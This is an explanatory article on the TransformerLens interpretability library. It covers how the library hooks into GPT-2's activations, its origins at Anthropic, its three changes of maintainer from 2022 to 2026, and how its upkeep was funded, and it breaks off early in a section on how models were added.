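# TransformerLens and its changes of maintainer, 2022 to 2026

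## What TransformerLens does and why Neel Nanda wrote it

TransformerLens is an open-source Python library for examining the internal workings of language models. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022 while doing independent research. Joseph Bloom, then Bryce Meyer, and then Jonah Larson have since taken over as its main maintainer. Most of its users work or study in a field called mechanistic interpretability.

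People choose how to train a neural network, but training gives them only millions or billions of numbers, called weights, with no description of the method those numbers carry out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, whereas other kinds of testing look only at outputs. In an early 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Nanda compared the work to recovering the source code of a compiled program, which runs but which nobody can read. He also acknowledged a decent chance that the whole approach would fail. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field in November 2026, still find it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that matter most for safety.

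A model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer uses it to compute an update, which is added to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block that processes each token separately. The model then outputs logits, the raw scores for each of the 50,257 tokens that could come next. Every number or array of numbers that the model computes along the way is called an activation.

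Hugging Face Transformers, the library that holds the standard code for most openly available language models, works well for people who only want to use a model, because they need only its logits. Interpretability researchers want to read the model's activations and change them.

### A short experiment on GPT-2 Small

The code below is slightly shortened from an example in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* and takes the form that versions 1 and 2 of the library use.

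```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
tokens = model.to_tokens(text)

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
pattern = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]

def silence_head(value, hook):
    value[:, :, 8, :] = 0.0
    return value

loss = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens,
    return_type="loss",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_v", silence_head)],
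)
```

The first lines load the model and convert a text into tokens. Nanda used the first sentence of the GPT-2 paper's abstract, which is 33 tokens long. `run_with_cache` then runs the model once and stores every activation under a name. The example selects the first layer's attention pattern, which has a 33-by-33 grid for each of the layer's 12 heads showing how much each position attends to each earlier one.

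The second half changes something. A hook is a named point in the model where a user's own function can read or replace an activation as the model runs. The function `silence_head` receives the values that the heads of the first layer are about to pass on, sets those of head 8 to zero and returns the result, and the model carries on from there as if it had computed the altered numbers itself. Researchers call this kind of removal ablation. (Nanda's prose in the notebook announces head 7, but his code zeroes head 8, counting from 0.)

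Silencing the head raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next token, from 3.999 to 5.453. The chance the model typically gave the right token fell from about 1 in 55 to about 1 in 233. That is a large effect for one head out of 144, but it comes from a single sentence, and some of it may result from setting the head's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of a model may rely on a head's average output. They replaced the head's output with that average instead and found the results less noisy.

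Hooks also allow a more informative experiment, activation patching. In the same notebook Nanda gave the model a prompt, an unfinished sentence that first names John and Mary as visitors to a shop and then has Mary handing over some milk. It breaks off just before the name of the person who receives it, so the right continuation is "John". He then swapped the second "Mary" for "John", which makes "Mary" the right answer. As his measure he took the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", which was 4.276 on the first prompt and −2.738 on the second. The experiment consists of running the second prompt again and again, each time overwriting the residual stream at one layer and one position with what it had been on the first prompt, and computing

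(patched difference − second-prompt difference) / (first-prompt difference − second-prompt difference).

A score near 1 means this activation alone was enough to restore the original answer, and a score near 0 means it made no difference. The information that determined the answer stayed at the position of the changed name through the early layers, until heads in layers 7 and 8 moved it to the last token, where the model uses it to make its prediction. Producing the full map takes around two hundred runs of the model and about a dozen lines of code.

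TransformerLens runs on PyTorch, whose own hooks attach to whole layers. TransformerLens adds hooks that attach to individual activations, so a researcher can access the inside of a layer without knowing how its author arranged the code. Activation names are also the same across models. To repeat an analysis on DistilGPT-2, a version of GPT-2 with half as many layers, Nanda changed the model name in the loading line and reused the rest of the code. This was possible because every supported model had to fit into HookedTransformer, a single rewritten transformer, but adding models to it later took a lot of work.

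Version 3, from April 2026, introduced a new way to load models, `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work as before, but users need to add one more call to prepare the weights in the old way.

### Garcon, and what Nanda missed after leaving Anthropic

Before he began TransformerLens, Nanda had worked as an interpretability researcher under Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic, where the team had a similar internal tool called Garcon. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described it in *Garcon* (December 2021). A researcher started a server that held a model, connected to it from a notebook, and attached functions to named "probe points" inside the model. Each function received the array of numbers at that point and could save it, replace it or leave it alone. One example in the write-up sets a neuron to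 zero, much as the code above does to a head.

Anthropic's team had built Garcon for models too large for one computer. Nanda kept its way of accessing a model's internals but dropped the servers. Elhage and colleagues had considered storing every intermediate value for later inspection, but a large model would produce an enormous amount of data, so Garcon saved only the values a probe specified. Data volume is much less of a problem with GPT-2 Small and a sentence or two of text, and TransformerLens's `run_with_cache` stores everything unless the user filters by name or stops the run at an early layer.

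Nanda gave his reasons in the TransformerLens README (the introductory page of a software project) from December 2022. He wrote that after leaving Anthropic and trying to do research alone, he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He said there was excellent software for using and training models, such as Hugging Face's libraries and DeepSpeed, but very little for studying how they work internally. He also wanted to make the field accessible to people outside companies with "real infrastructure", and argued that many open problems needed only a small model and a notebook in Colab, Google's service for running Python in a browser. This is Nanda's own account, but the Garcon write-up is consistent with it. Elhage and colleagues offered to talk to other labs about building something similar, but explained that their own implementation was closely tied to Anthropic's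 model code and machines, so independent researchers could not run it.

Nanda said he designed the library for short feedback loops, with as little time as possible between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result, so that research would feel like play. This too has a precedent at Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues wrote of the "time to first plot" and kept servers running with commonly used models already loaded, because loading was slow. Nanda's aim explains much of the library's design, including why it caches everything and loads any model by its name alone. The drawback, which he admitted from the start, is that code that must behave like many slightly different models is hard to read. In TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, he advises newcomers to begin with a separate, cleaner implementation of GPT-2 that he wrote for the purpose.

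### First releases and first contributors

The library was originally called EasyTransformer. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, published their paper in November 2022 with a link to code in a repository of that name. By the time the library reached PyPI, the Python package index, it had been renamed TransformerLens. The release history on piwheels' *transformer-lens* page dates version 0.2.0 to 25 December 2022 and version 1.0.0 to 16 January 2023. According to the 1.0.0 release notes, reproduced on Safety's *Transformer-lens* page, the new version number reflects "the library being fairly stable".

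Those notes also list each pull request that went into a release. A pull request is a proposed code change that a maintainer accepts or rejects. People other than Nanda wrote 3 of the 6 in version 1.0.0, 10 of the 14 in version 1.1.0 three weeks later, and 16 of the 17 in version 1.2.1, released on 19 March, within about three months of the first PyPI release. These counts overstate their share of the work, because a corrected equation and a new set of research utilities each count as one pull request. Much of what outsiders sent in concerned tests, documentation and packaging, while Nanda's four pull requests in 1.1.0 included the tools for activation patching.

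Still, some of the small changes mattered. Hooks stay attached to a model until something removes them, so in early versions an experiment that crashed halfway could leave its alterations in place and distort the next one without warning. A contributor with the username joelburget fixed this in version 1.1.0 by making `run_with_hooks` remove its hooks even after an error. Other contributors were clearly users too. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, and Callum McDougall, who wrote the best-known course on the library, each contributed several changes. Joseph Bloom first appears in version 1.2 with four pull requests, one of which set up the documentation site and resolved issue 132 (issues are public bug reports or feature requests).

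A project's primary maintainer decides what enters the code, reviews the changes that others propose and publishes new versions. Having many contributors does not by itself lighten that job, because the maintainer has to review each pull request. In early 2023 Nanda was the primary maintainer, and the repository was under his personal account. Filan introduced him in the interview as about to join DeepMind's interpretability team, and Nanda writes in *About Me* that he now runs it. Larson, the most recent primary maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that he started in February 2026.

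### Early research, and the code that came to depend on the library

The paper by Wang and colleagues was the first prominent result produced with the library. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, a task called indirect object identification. They worked backwards from the logits and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The paper also describes backup heads that take over the copying only after a researcher knocks out the usual ones, so removing a head can understate its importance. The circuit failed the hardest of the paper's completeness tests.

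*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, January 2023) analysed small transformers that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Networks trained on this task first memorise their examples and only much later, and apparently suddenly, begin to generalise, which is known as "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the networks had learned to represent the numbers as rotations around a circle. By measuring this mechanism during training, they showed that it had been growing gradually before the sudden improvement became visible. The TransformerLens gallery of research done with the library lists this paper along with work by Conmy and others on automating the search for circuits.

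Barez and colleagues place the first two papers among those that extended circuit research from image models to language models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a paper from May 2026, returns to the name-completion task on the same model, partly because there was already work on which heads do what.

Each piece of research like this leaves behind a dependent project, meaning code that needs TransformerLens to run. Courses and other software also depend on TransformerLens. McDougall's tutorials, part of the ARENA programme for people entering AI safety research, teach the field through TransformerLens exercises with worked solutions. The documentation of Tuned Lens, a separate library for reading a model's predictions off its intermediate layers, includes a tutorial that calls TransformerLens hooks by name. If a maintainer renames one of those hooks or changes what it returns,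 the tutorial fails or gives different numbers until someone updates it.

This problem affected the Redwood code almost immediately. Around the time of the renaming, Nanda made several breaking changes, which can stop existing code from working or alter its results. To run code written for EasyTransformer, people had to install an old snapshot of the library labelled v1, which predates version 1.0.0.

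## Handing the library to a new maintainer

TransformerLens has changed maintainers three times. Nanda passed it to Joseph Bloom in 2023, Bloom passed it to Bryce Meyer in April 2024, and Jonah Larson took over from Meyer in February 2026. All three successors had contributed code before taking over. Meyer and Larson each introduced themselves to users in a long release announcement, which makes their handovers fairly easy to follow. There is less evidence for the first handover, and it is scattered across grant pages, release notes and old copies of the README.

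### From Neel Nanda to Joseph Bloom, 2023

Bloom started as a TransformerLens user studying decision transformers, which learn to act in a simple simulated world by predicting the next move in recorded play. He used the library to view the models' activations and ablate parts of them. The README still links to his scripts as an example of the library in use.

Joseph Bloom was a researcher with some professional experience of data work, not a career software engineer. He has a double degree in computational biology and statistics from the University of Melbourne, according to *Joseph Bloom*, a profile by MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Bloom writes in his profile on the funding site Manifund that he spent two years as a data scientist at a startup that studied proteins. He had also been a student on the ARENA programme, and in EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), the evaluator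 of a grant for his research reported a reference's opinion that he had been among its top three participants.

In his Manifund profile, Bloom calls himself "one of two current maintainers" of TransformerLens. The profile is undated, but he probably wrote it in 2023, because Manifund records a grant to him in July of that year and the profile describes research on reinforcement learning (training by reward), which he had dropped for another topic by early 2024. He does not name the other maintainer. Nanda is the most likely candidate, since the repository was still under his account, but it could have been one of several other regular contributors. The TransformerLens README for version 1.6.1 lists Bloom as the only maintainer and Nanda as the creator, and the suggested citation credits both.

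That README line is the closest thing to a public announcement of the change. Neither man seems to have published an account of who proposed it, exactly when it took effect or which duties Bloom took over. Nanda supervised Bloom's research at MATS while Bloom was maintainer. The repository also stayed on Nanda's account throughout, so Nanda kept ultimate control of it whether or not he did any of the daily work.

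Bloom maintained the library alongside his grant-funded research. The release notes for versions 1.11.0 to 1.15.0, which Safety reproduces, list 19 pull requests. Bloom wrote one, which made the tests pass on Apple's graphics hardware, and Nanda wrote none. Seven of the others added models, including Mistral 7B, Qwen and Gemma, and most of the rest were fixes. Somebody had to review these changes before they were merged, but the notes record only who wrote each one, so Bloom's share of the reviewing is unclear.

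### From Joseph Bloom to Bryce Meyer, April 2024

In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer recalls that Bloom asked him at the end of March 2024 whether he might be interested in becoming primary maintainer. Meyer started part-time at the beginning of April. He does not say why Bloom wanted to hand over the role or whether Bloom stayed available to help. Bloom did write one of the pull requests in version 1.16.0, the first release after the ones above.

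Meyer was a software engineer with just under 15 years of experience, ranging from embedded computing to the design of APIs, the functions and names through which other people's code uses a library. He had been involved in machine learning for a couple of years and in AI safety for nine months. He had already contributed code to TransformerLens when Bloom offered him the job. According to Safety, he and Bloom were both thanked in the notes for version 1.2.2, which followed version 1.2.1 of March 2023. In version 1.11.0, he repaired an automatic accuracy test that had been failing for one of the supported models.

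Meyer wrote that his background was in engineering, not research, and that he would need to talk to users a lot to find out whether the library met their needs. In his first month he spoke with about a dozen of them, and he invited anyone else, from beginners to experts, to book a call.

#### The waiting pull requests

Many of the pull requests Meyer inherited had been waiting "for quite some time". A pull request gets harder to accept as it ages, because the code around it changes and its author may have moved on. Meyer reports that he and the contributors dealt with all of them in that first month and merged around 30, from around 20 people, but he does not say how many he turned down.

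The release notes support his figures. Safety lists 28 pull requests from 16 people in versions 1.16.0 and 1.17.0, and a few more probably went straight into version 2.0. Ten of the 16 people were contributing to TransformerLens for the first time.

The notes also show roughly how long some of these people had waited. GitHub, the website that hosts the code, numbers pull requests in the order people open them. At least 12 of the 27 in version 1.16.0 have lower numbers than the newest one in version 1.15.0, so they were already open when that version came out. The oldest, number 465, lets a researcher store activations for only some positions in a text, which saves memory. It missed at least four releases before Meyer's first month. Another, which lets researchers load a compressed form of Llama, missed at least two. It is unclear from the numbers whether a change was waiting for a reviewer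 or for its author to finish it, but Meyer's description suggests that the delays were mostly on the reviewers' side.

Eight of the 28 were Meyer's own, and five of those dealt with the library's demonstration notebooks, several of which had stopped working. He left one notebook tied to version 1.1.1, which was more than a year old by then. While updating the demos, he found a handful of places where earlier releases had renamed things that users' code relied on, which led him to adopt stricter rules for releases.

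The issue list, however, was still full of unaddressed reports at the end of the first month. Meyer planned to spend the next month sorting through all of them and fixing whatever was easy, after which he expected both lists to stay up to date. That did not fully happen, and two years later Larson wrote that the number of open issues requesting particular models had kept growing. Such a request takes much longer to resolve than a finished pull request takes to review, because somebody still has to write the code.

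#### Changes to how the project ran

Meyer told users about the handover in the version 2.0 announcement, about a month after he started. The announcement also described several changes that mattered mainly to contributors.

Until then, contributors had sent their changes to the main copy of the code. The project generated its documentation from that copy, so the documentation often described features that had not been released yet. Meyer created a separate development copy, or branch, for new work and reserved the main one for releases and urgent fixes. Larson's team still worked this way when version 3.0 came out in 2026.

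He also split up a file of nearly 3,000 lines that held 18 of the library's building blocks in no useful order, giving each its own file. Existing code that imported them continued to work. He separated the tests that check one piece of code in isolation from those that check several pieces together, so that a failure would make it easier to locate the fault. Meyer presents these changes as a help to contributors, but such changes also make a library easier to hand over, because the next maintainer has less to remember.

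At the time he hoped to work on TransformerLens full-time for at least a year, which depended on finding money for it.

### From Bryce Meyer to Jonah Larson, February 2026

Larson is a software engineer with ten years of experience, mostly in business software. He had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in an earlier job, and Meyer introduced him to TransformerLens and to interpretability. Larson followed Meyer's work on version 3.0 from the summer of 2025, began contributing that autumn and became primary maintainer in February 2026. The only reason he gives for the handover is that Meyer needed "to take a step back".

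Larson told users he had taken over in the version 3.0 announcement on 17 April 2026, about two months after the handover. This is the only one of the three handovers with a clear statement that the previous maintainer stayed to help. Larson credits Meyer with much of the new version's design and calls him "an invaluable resource" during the final stretch.

Larson needed that help because he had inherited an unfinished replacement of the library's core. In a 2025 progress report on Manifund, Meyer wrote that the test version already covered about 90% of what people did with version 2. He had decided not to release it officially until it covered everything. The rest was still unfinished when Larson took over, and the new core had been in development for more than a year by the time of the release.

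The two engineers did the work in opposite orders. Meyer first cleared the waiting pull requests, then published a new major version that changed little for most users. Larson came in to finish version 3.0. He accepted some contributions to the older system along the way, and wrote that they had helped him see what the new version needed to fix, but he left the remaining open pull requests for the month after the release. He doesn't say how many there were, so the two backlogs are hard to compare. Outside contributors may have had to wait longer because of this order, but leaving the new core unfinished would have meant maintaining two versions of the library for longer, while Meyer held most of the knowledge of the new one.

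Like Meyer, Larson let users book calls with him, and he planned a permanent survey for those who preferred not to. Version 3.1.0 was out by 3 May 2026, according to the package tracker Depscope, a little over two weeks after 3.0.

None of the three seems to have got the job through an open call for applicants. Bloom had been a user and contributor, in a field small enough that he and Nanda were soon working together. Bloom asked Meyer directly, and Meyer brought in a former colleague. This kind of search is quick and favours people whose work the current maintainer has already seen, but it depends on that maintainer knowing somebody suitable who has the time.

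### Accounts, permissions and knowledge

A new maintainer has to take control of several things kept in different places. Only some of these transfers have left public traces.

The repository is the most important thing to hand over. On GitHub, a repository under a personal account has a single owner, who can let other people change the code but is the only person who can delete the repository, transfer it or decide who else gets access. An organisation account can have several owners, so control need not depend on one person's login. TransformerLens was on Nanda's personal account, neelnanda-io, throughout Bloom's time as maintainer and into Meyer's first month, when the links in the notes for version 1.17.0 still led there. By version 2.2 they led to an organisation account, TransformerLensOrg, as the notes on Safety show. The repository therefore moved between those two releases, after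 Meyer took over. Meyer and Larson do not mention the move in their announcements or explain who owns the organisation account.

The move caused little disruption for users because GitHub redirects a repository's old address to its new one. The redirect works as long as nobody creates another repository with the same name under the old account. One software directory still lists a copy of the TransformerLens README under Nanda's account, although the links in that copy point to the organisation.

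Control of the repository does not include the right to publish on PyPI, which has its own accounts and permissions. If the only person with PyPI access became unreachable, a new maintainer could keep improving the code but could not release it under the name users already install. In September 2024, about five months after Meyer took charge, the security company Snyk counted 90 contributors to TransformerLens and one maintainer account on its PyPI package. Snyk's summary omits the account holder's name. The risk may be smaller than that number suggests, because the repository has an automatic release job, and such a job can publish new versions without the maintainer logging in to PyPI. Releases have continued since the handovers, with versions 3.0 and 3.1.0 both reaching PyPI under Larson.

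A new maintainer receives the documentation with the repository, because the project builds its documentation site from files stored there. The teaching material is more spread out. In June 2026 the TransformerLens README still sent readers to Nanda's personal website for the main demonstration, the beginner's guide, the glossary, the reading list and a list of open problems. It also recommended a "video tutorial from me", where "me" still referred to Nanda, although three maintainers had followed him. If his website went offline, Larson could change the links but would have to find or write replacements for the pages.

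Users can also reach the maintainers in a shared Slack workspace for people who do interpretability with open-source tools. The README directs people there if they want to propose a large change or get a maintainer's opinion. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, a contributor, wrote on the Manifund page in 2025 that Meyer actively answered questions there and used what he heard to plan the library. Each new maintainer took over that role along with the rest of the job, but there is no public information on who administers the workspace or whether that has changed.

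Knowledge of the code is the hardest of these to transfer, because giving someone access to an account doesn't pass it on. Bloom, Meyer and Larson all learned some of it by contributing before they took over, and Larson had watched and contributed for about half a year. None of the outgoing maintainers appears to have published handover notes. But Larson could ask his predecessor, and he had the tests and separate files that Meyer had introduced.

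Some of the knowledge also stayed with people who had given up the job or never held it. After the move to the organisation account, Nanda added support for Google's Gemma 2 models, according to release notes on Safety, but in 2025 he wrote on Manifund that he had not been closely involved "for a while". Callum McDougall of ARENA fixed a fault in how version 2.2 handled the output of attention heads. Fabian Degen, an Oxford master's student whom Meyer mentored, probably knows the newer code better than either of them. He describes himself as the fourth-largest contributor in the library's history. He wrote much of the layer that lets version 2 code run on version 3, which is one of the places where a new maintainer would be most likely to break something by accident.

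### Who maintains the library in late 2026

The README from June 2026 is inconsistent about who maintains the library. Its opening lines name Meyer and Larson as maintainers, while the credits further down name only Meyer. The suggested citation still lists Nanda and Bloom as authors and gives the year as 2022. A citation gives credit and does not have to change with each new maintainer, but it could mislead someone looking for a person to contact.

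The credits line is most likely out of date. Something similar happened at the previous handover, when a copy of the TransformerLens README that already described a feature from Meyer's first month still listed Bloom as the maintainer. Larson's own account is better evidence. He wrote in April 2026 that he had been the primary maintainer since February, and the opening lines of the README also list him as a maintainer.

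No later change has become public, so as of late 2026 Larson is the primary maintainer. The first lines of the README still list Meyer with him. Neither has explained whether Meyer still reviews pull requests or publishes releases, or mainly answers Larson's questions about the code Meyer designed.

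## Paying for maintenance

TransformerLens is free to use and earns nothing, so its maintainers have had to find money elsewhere. The known funding has been grants and donations to individuals, for periods of two months to a year.

### Research grants to Joseph Bloom

Bloom maintained the library while living on money for his own research. In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $50,000 for six months of work on decision transformers. The fund belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, and mostly made small grants to people working on risks from advanced AI. That July Bloom raised another $51,400 through Manifund, in two donations of $25,000 and six small ones, according to the transactions on his profile. By early 2024 he also had six months of funding from Lightspeed Grants.

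The published reasons for these grants concern Bloom's research. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the first one for EA Funds, praised Bloom's early results and argued that too few people were studying the internals of models trained with rewards. Bloom's progress report on Manifund covers two research posts and his new topic, sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into concepts that people can often recognise. He lists no work on TransformerLens among the results. His donors therefore supported the library only indirectly, by letting him decide how to use his time.

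Bloom's donors gave him a lot of freedom. When he wanted to change topic, he asked the two main ones and they agreed. This kind of grant makes it easy to fit some maintenance around research, but gives the maintainer little reason to put maintenance first. Bloom measured his progress by improvements in methods for understanding neural networks, and reviewing someone else's pull request would rarely have counted as one. This may partly explain why so many pull requests were waiting when Meyer took over, although neither man has said so.

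### Meyer's grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

Meyer received his first grant from the fund, for $50,000, before he became primary maintainer. The fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists the grant under August 2023 as a stipend for building open-source interpretability tools. It does not name TransformerLens or say how long the money was meant to last. The grant is sometimes dated April 2023, but that is hard to reconcile with Meyer's own account. Around the start of May 2024 he mentioned nine months in AI safety, which go back only to about August 2023.

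August 2023 was a difficult time to apply, because the fund was short of money and its standard for applications peaked around September. Over the whole period it accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%. It was willing to pay for tools, though. A month before Meyer's award, it had given Sviatoslav Chalnev $35,000 for six months of interpretability research and open-source tooling.

The second grant, dated April 2024, provided $90,000 for a year of Meyer's work as primary maintainer of TransformerLens. Zhang and colleagues do not list it, although their table includes several other awards from that month. The omission may mean little, because their report officially covers awards only through the end of March, but it leaves the amount and date less certain than those of the first grant.

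By then the fund had announced that it would be stricter with mechanistic interpretability applications because other funders had become more interested in the field. Zhang and colleagues call this a mild to moderate change. It could have made a second year of funding harder to get, though there is no public record of whether Meyer asked for one.

### The appeal of July 2025

In July 2025, Meyer appealed for money on Manifund under the title "TransformerLens - Bridge Funding". He asked for $10,000 to spend two months on the library's new core, and $3,000 for his mentee Fabian Degen. The full goal was $30,000, which he said would be enough for him to manage the library for the rest of 2025.

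The yearly grant works out to $7,500 a month and the appeal to $5,000, a third less. The full goal implies a rate similar to the appeal's, since the $27,000 left after Degen's $3,000 would come to $5,400 a month if it had to last from August to December.

EA Funds often offered people about 70% of what they could earn for similar work in industry, especially if they were new to grants. The last column below shows the industry salary each rate would imply at 70%.

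| Funding | Amount and period | Per month | Per year at that rate | Implied industry salary |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bloom's research grant, February 2023 | $50,000 for 6 months | $8,333 | $100,000 | $142,900 |
| Meyer's maintenance grant, April 2024 | $90,000 for 12 months | $7,500 | $90,000 | $128,600 |
| Meyer's request, July 2025 | $10,000 for 2 months | $5,000 | $60,000 | $85,700 |

These comparisons are rough because pay depends on where someone lives, and the appeal does not give Meyer's hours, so part of the drop could reflect less work. Still, $60,000 a year is not much for an engineer with some 15 years of experience, especially one who is self-employed. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, suggested in the same EA Funds report that self-employed people need 20% to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. By that estimate, Meyer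 was asking for the equivalent of an employee's salary of about $43,000 to $50,000.

#### Was there a gap in Meyer's pay?

If the $90,000 covered a year from April 2024, it ran out at the end of March 2025, about three months before the appeal. But the paid year may have started later, since Meyer was still part-time a month into the job. A year that began in July 2024 would have ended just as the appeal went up. Meyer could also have made the money last longer than planned. The gap between the money running out and the appeal was therefore probably between zero and a few months.

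By the time of the appeal, Meyer had a working proof of concept for the new core, which was work that would not appear in an ordinary release. A lack of releases in those months therefore would not show that he had stopped working because he ran short of money.

#### Who gave, and why

Most of the known money came from Neel Nanda. His donation list on Manifund shows $13,000 for TransformerLens, exactly the amount needed for Degen's share and two months of Meyer's work. Nanda is a regrantor, which means Manifund gives him a budget to distribute to projects he chooses. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows two more donations from regrantors, about $3,000 from Ryan Kidd in July and $2,000 from Austin Chen in August. The three donations total about $18,000, or 60% of the full goal. Donors outside the regranting programme may have given more. At the appeal's rate, $18,000 would pay for Degen's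 share and three months of Meyer's work.

Nanda argued that open-source research tools greatly help people outside large organisations, that TransformerLens was popular, and that he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to solve. He declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and several of his own projects would benefit from the work, although he would not gain financially.

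Nanda had also suggested that Meyer apply. He probably knew better than any other donor what the library needed, so his support is good evidence that the work was useful. It is weaker evidence that such maintenance can attract money from people without a personal connection to the project. Kidd and Chen together gave about $5,000, enough for one month of Meyer's time.

Chen donated after reading a comment by Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who had counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens. Some belonged to researchers at Meta, Redwood Research, and the AI evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. Ali considered Meyer the best person to keep the library stable, citing his past contributions and how quickly he had adapted it to new models. Callum McDougall wrote that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating the ARENA course, and that keeping such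 libraries running smoothly was difficult and neglected.

By Ali's figure of 500 repositories, maintenance at $90,000 a year costs only about $180 per repository. Some of these are probably abandoned experiments or copies of course exercises, so the cost per active project is higher. But none of the organisations Ali named is among the library's known funders. They can all use TransformerLens without contributing, so its maintenance depends on voluntary funding.

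Regrantors gave out about $2.0 million in Manifund's 2025 grant cycle, and TransformerLens received less than 1% of it. That summer Nanda gave $6,800 to projects of the group Decode Research, including SAELens, Bloom's library for sparse autoencoders. In October he gave $19,703 to Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models. Regrantors were thus willing to support research software, but mostly in amounts that would pay an engineer for a few months.

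### Funding in 2026

Meyer later posted an update under the appeal, saying that full-time development "has been funded through the end of the year". He probably meant 2026. Manifund shows only roughly how long ago a comment was posted, but the donors' comments place the update in early 2026, most likely February or March.

He did not name the funder. Manifund's list of regrants, which runs to June 2026, includes no payment to TransformerLens after Chen's, and Nanda's donation list includes none after his $13,000. So the money probably came from outside the regranting programme.

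It is unclear who received the funding. Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026, around the time of the update, and "full-time development" could refer to his work, Meyer's or both. Larson does not mention pay in the version 3.0 announcement, and neither he nor Meyer has linked the handover to money.

If Meyer did mean 2026, the funding runs out at the end of December. No one has announced a renewal.

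### Short grants or a salaried job

Speed is one reason to pay maintainers through small personal grants. Manifund said, when describing its Falcon Fund, that one of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, had made funding decisions in under a week, and that Manifund could then send the money in under three days. An institution would usually take far longer to create and fill a post. Small grants also reach people who have no institution supporting them. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders do not make grants that small.

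A short grant also limits what a donor can lose. Nanda could pay for two months, see what Meyer produced and then decide whether to give more. A grant leaves the maintainer some independence too. A maintainer employed by one laboratory might come under pressure to put its needs first, and could end up with a tool that outsiders cannot run, like Anthropic's Garcon.

The drawbacks fall mostly on the person doing the work. EA Funds acknowledged that its grants came without health insurance, an office or administrative support, and often offered less financial security than a full-time job. A maintainer on a two-month grant has to start looking for the next one almost immediately. A short grant may also run out before the task is finished. Meyer expected to bring the new core to its test version in his two months, but the official release came nine months after the appeal.

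Larsen thought people tended to get more done in an organisation than on their own, and encouraged Bloom to apply for several jobs before relying on grants. Bloom interviewed at DeepMind, which turned him down. He reported that one respected researcher thought he might learn more from independent work than from a job, and that Nanda disagreed. Their disagreement was about how a new researcher learns, which matters less for an engineer as experienced as Meyer.

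The best argument for employing a maintainer is that maintenance never finishes. A researcher can end a six-month grant with a paper, but a library's users will keep reporting bugs and asking for new models after the grant runs out. A salary also pays for work that is hard to describe in a grant application, such as answering questions or tidying up tests.

Institutions can get longer commitments than Meyer did. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, recommended $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research on interpreting language models at Northeastern University. The grant was for research, not for maintaining a library, but its length would let a university offer someone a proper contract. A company could also take on the whole team. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, in March 2023. In 2026 his company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging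 Face, a move meant to secure the long-term progress of such software (Willison, 2026).

Employing a maintainer does not guarantee that maintenance will continue, since the employer can move them to other work or lose interest in the library. A maintainer may also step down because of a new job. Nanda handed over TransformerLens in the same year that he was due to join DeepMind, although he has not said that this was the reason.

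On balance, a salaried post or a grant of several years seems better for routine work, and short grants for tasks with a clear end, such as adding a group of models. The yearly grant to Meyer came closest to this. The appeal asked for money for a specific project and, if it raised enough, for general upkeep.

A future maintainer will not be able to apply to the fund that paid Meyer. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced in 2026 that the fund's managers were leaving for other work and that it would close. One manager said that some of the grants he had been most excited about, including grants to individuals, were legally complicated and took disproportionate time.

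EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which expects its grants to be typically below $150,000. Another year at Meyer's old rate would fall within that range. But the new fund mainly wants to back early-stage projects, and expects most of its grants to achieve little while a few succeed spectacularly. Routine maintenance of a four-year-old library is unlikely to succeed spectacularly, because most of its value lies in keeping existing research code from breaking. A maintainer might do better with Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors plan to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. It accepts applications from individuals and expects to hold a round about every three months.

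## Adding a model in versions 1 and 2

When Meyer spoke with users in 2024, one of their most common complaints was that TransformerLens did not support the model they wanted to study. In 2026 Larson called adding models the biggest pain point of versions 1 and 2. Hugging Face Transformers already had working code for most of these models, but TransformerLens took only the weights and ran them through its own transformer, HookedTransformer. For each new architecture (the design that a family of models shares), somebody had to fit the model into HookedTransformer and then check that it produced the same logits as the original.

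### One transformer for every model

HookedTransformer has one set of building blocks, and a list of settings determines how they behave. GPT-2 and Llama run through the same attention code with different settings, so their weights need the same layout. GPT-2's original code keeps a layer's query, key and value weights in one matrix, while Llama's keeps them in three. In HookedTransformer, a researcher finds the query weights of head 8 in the same place for both models.

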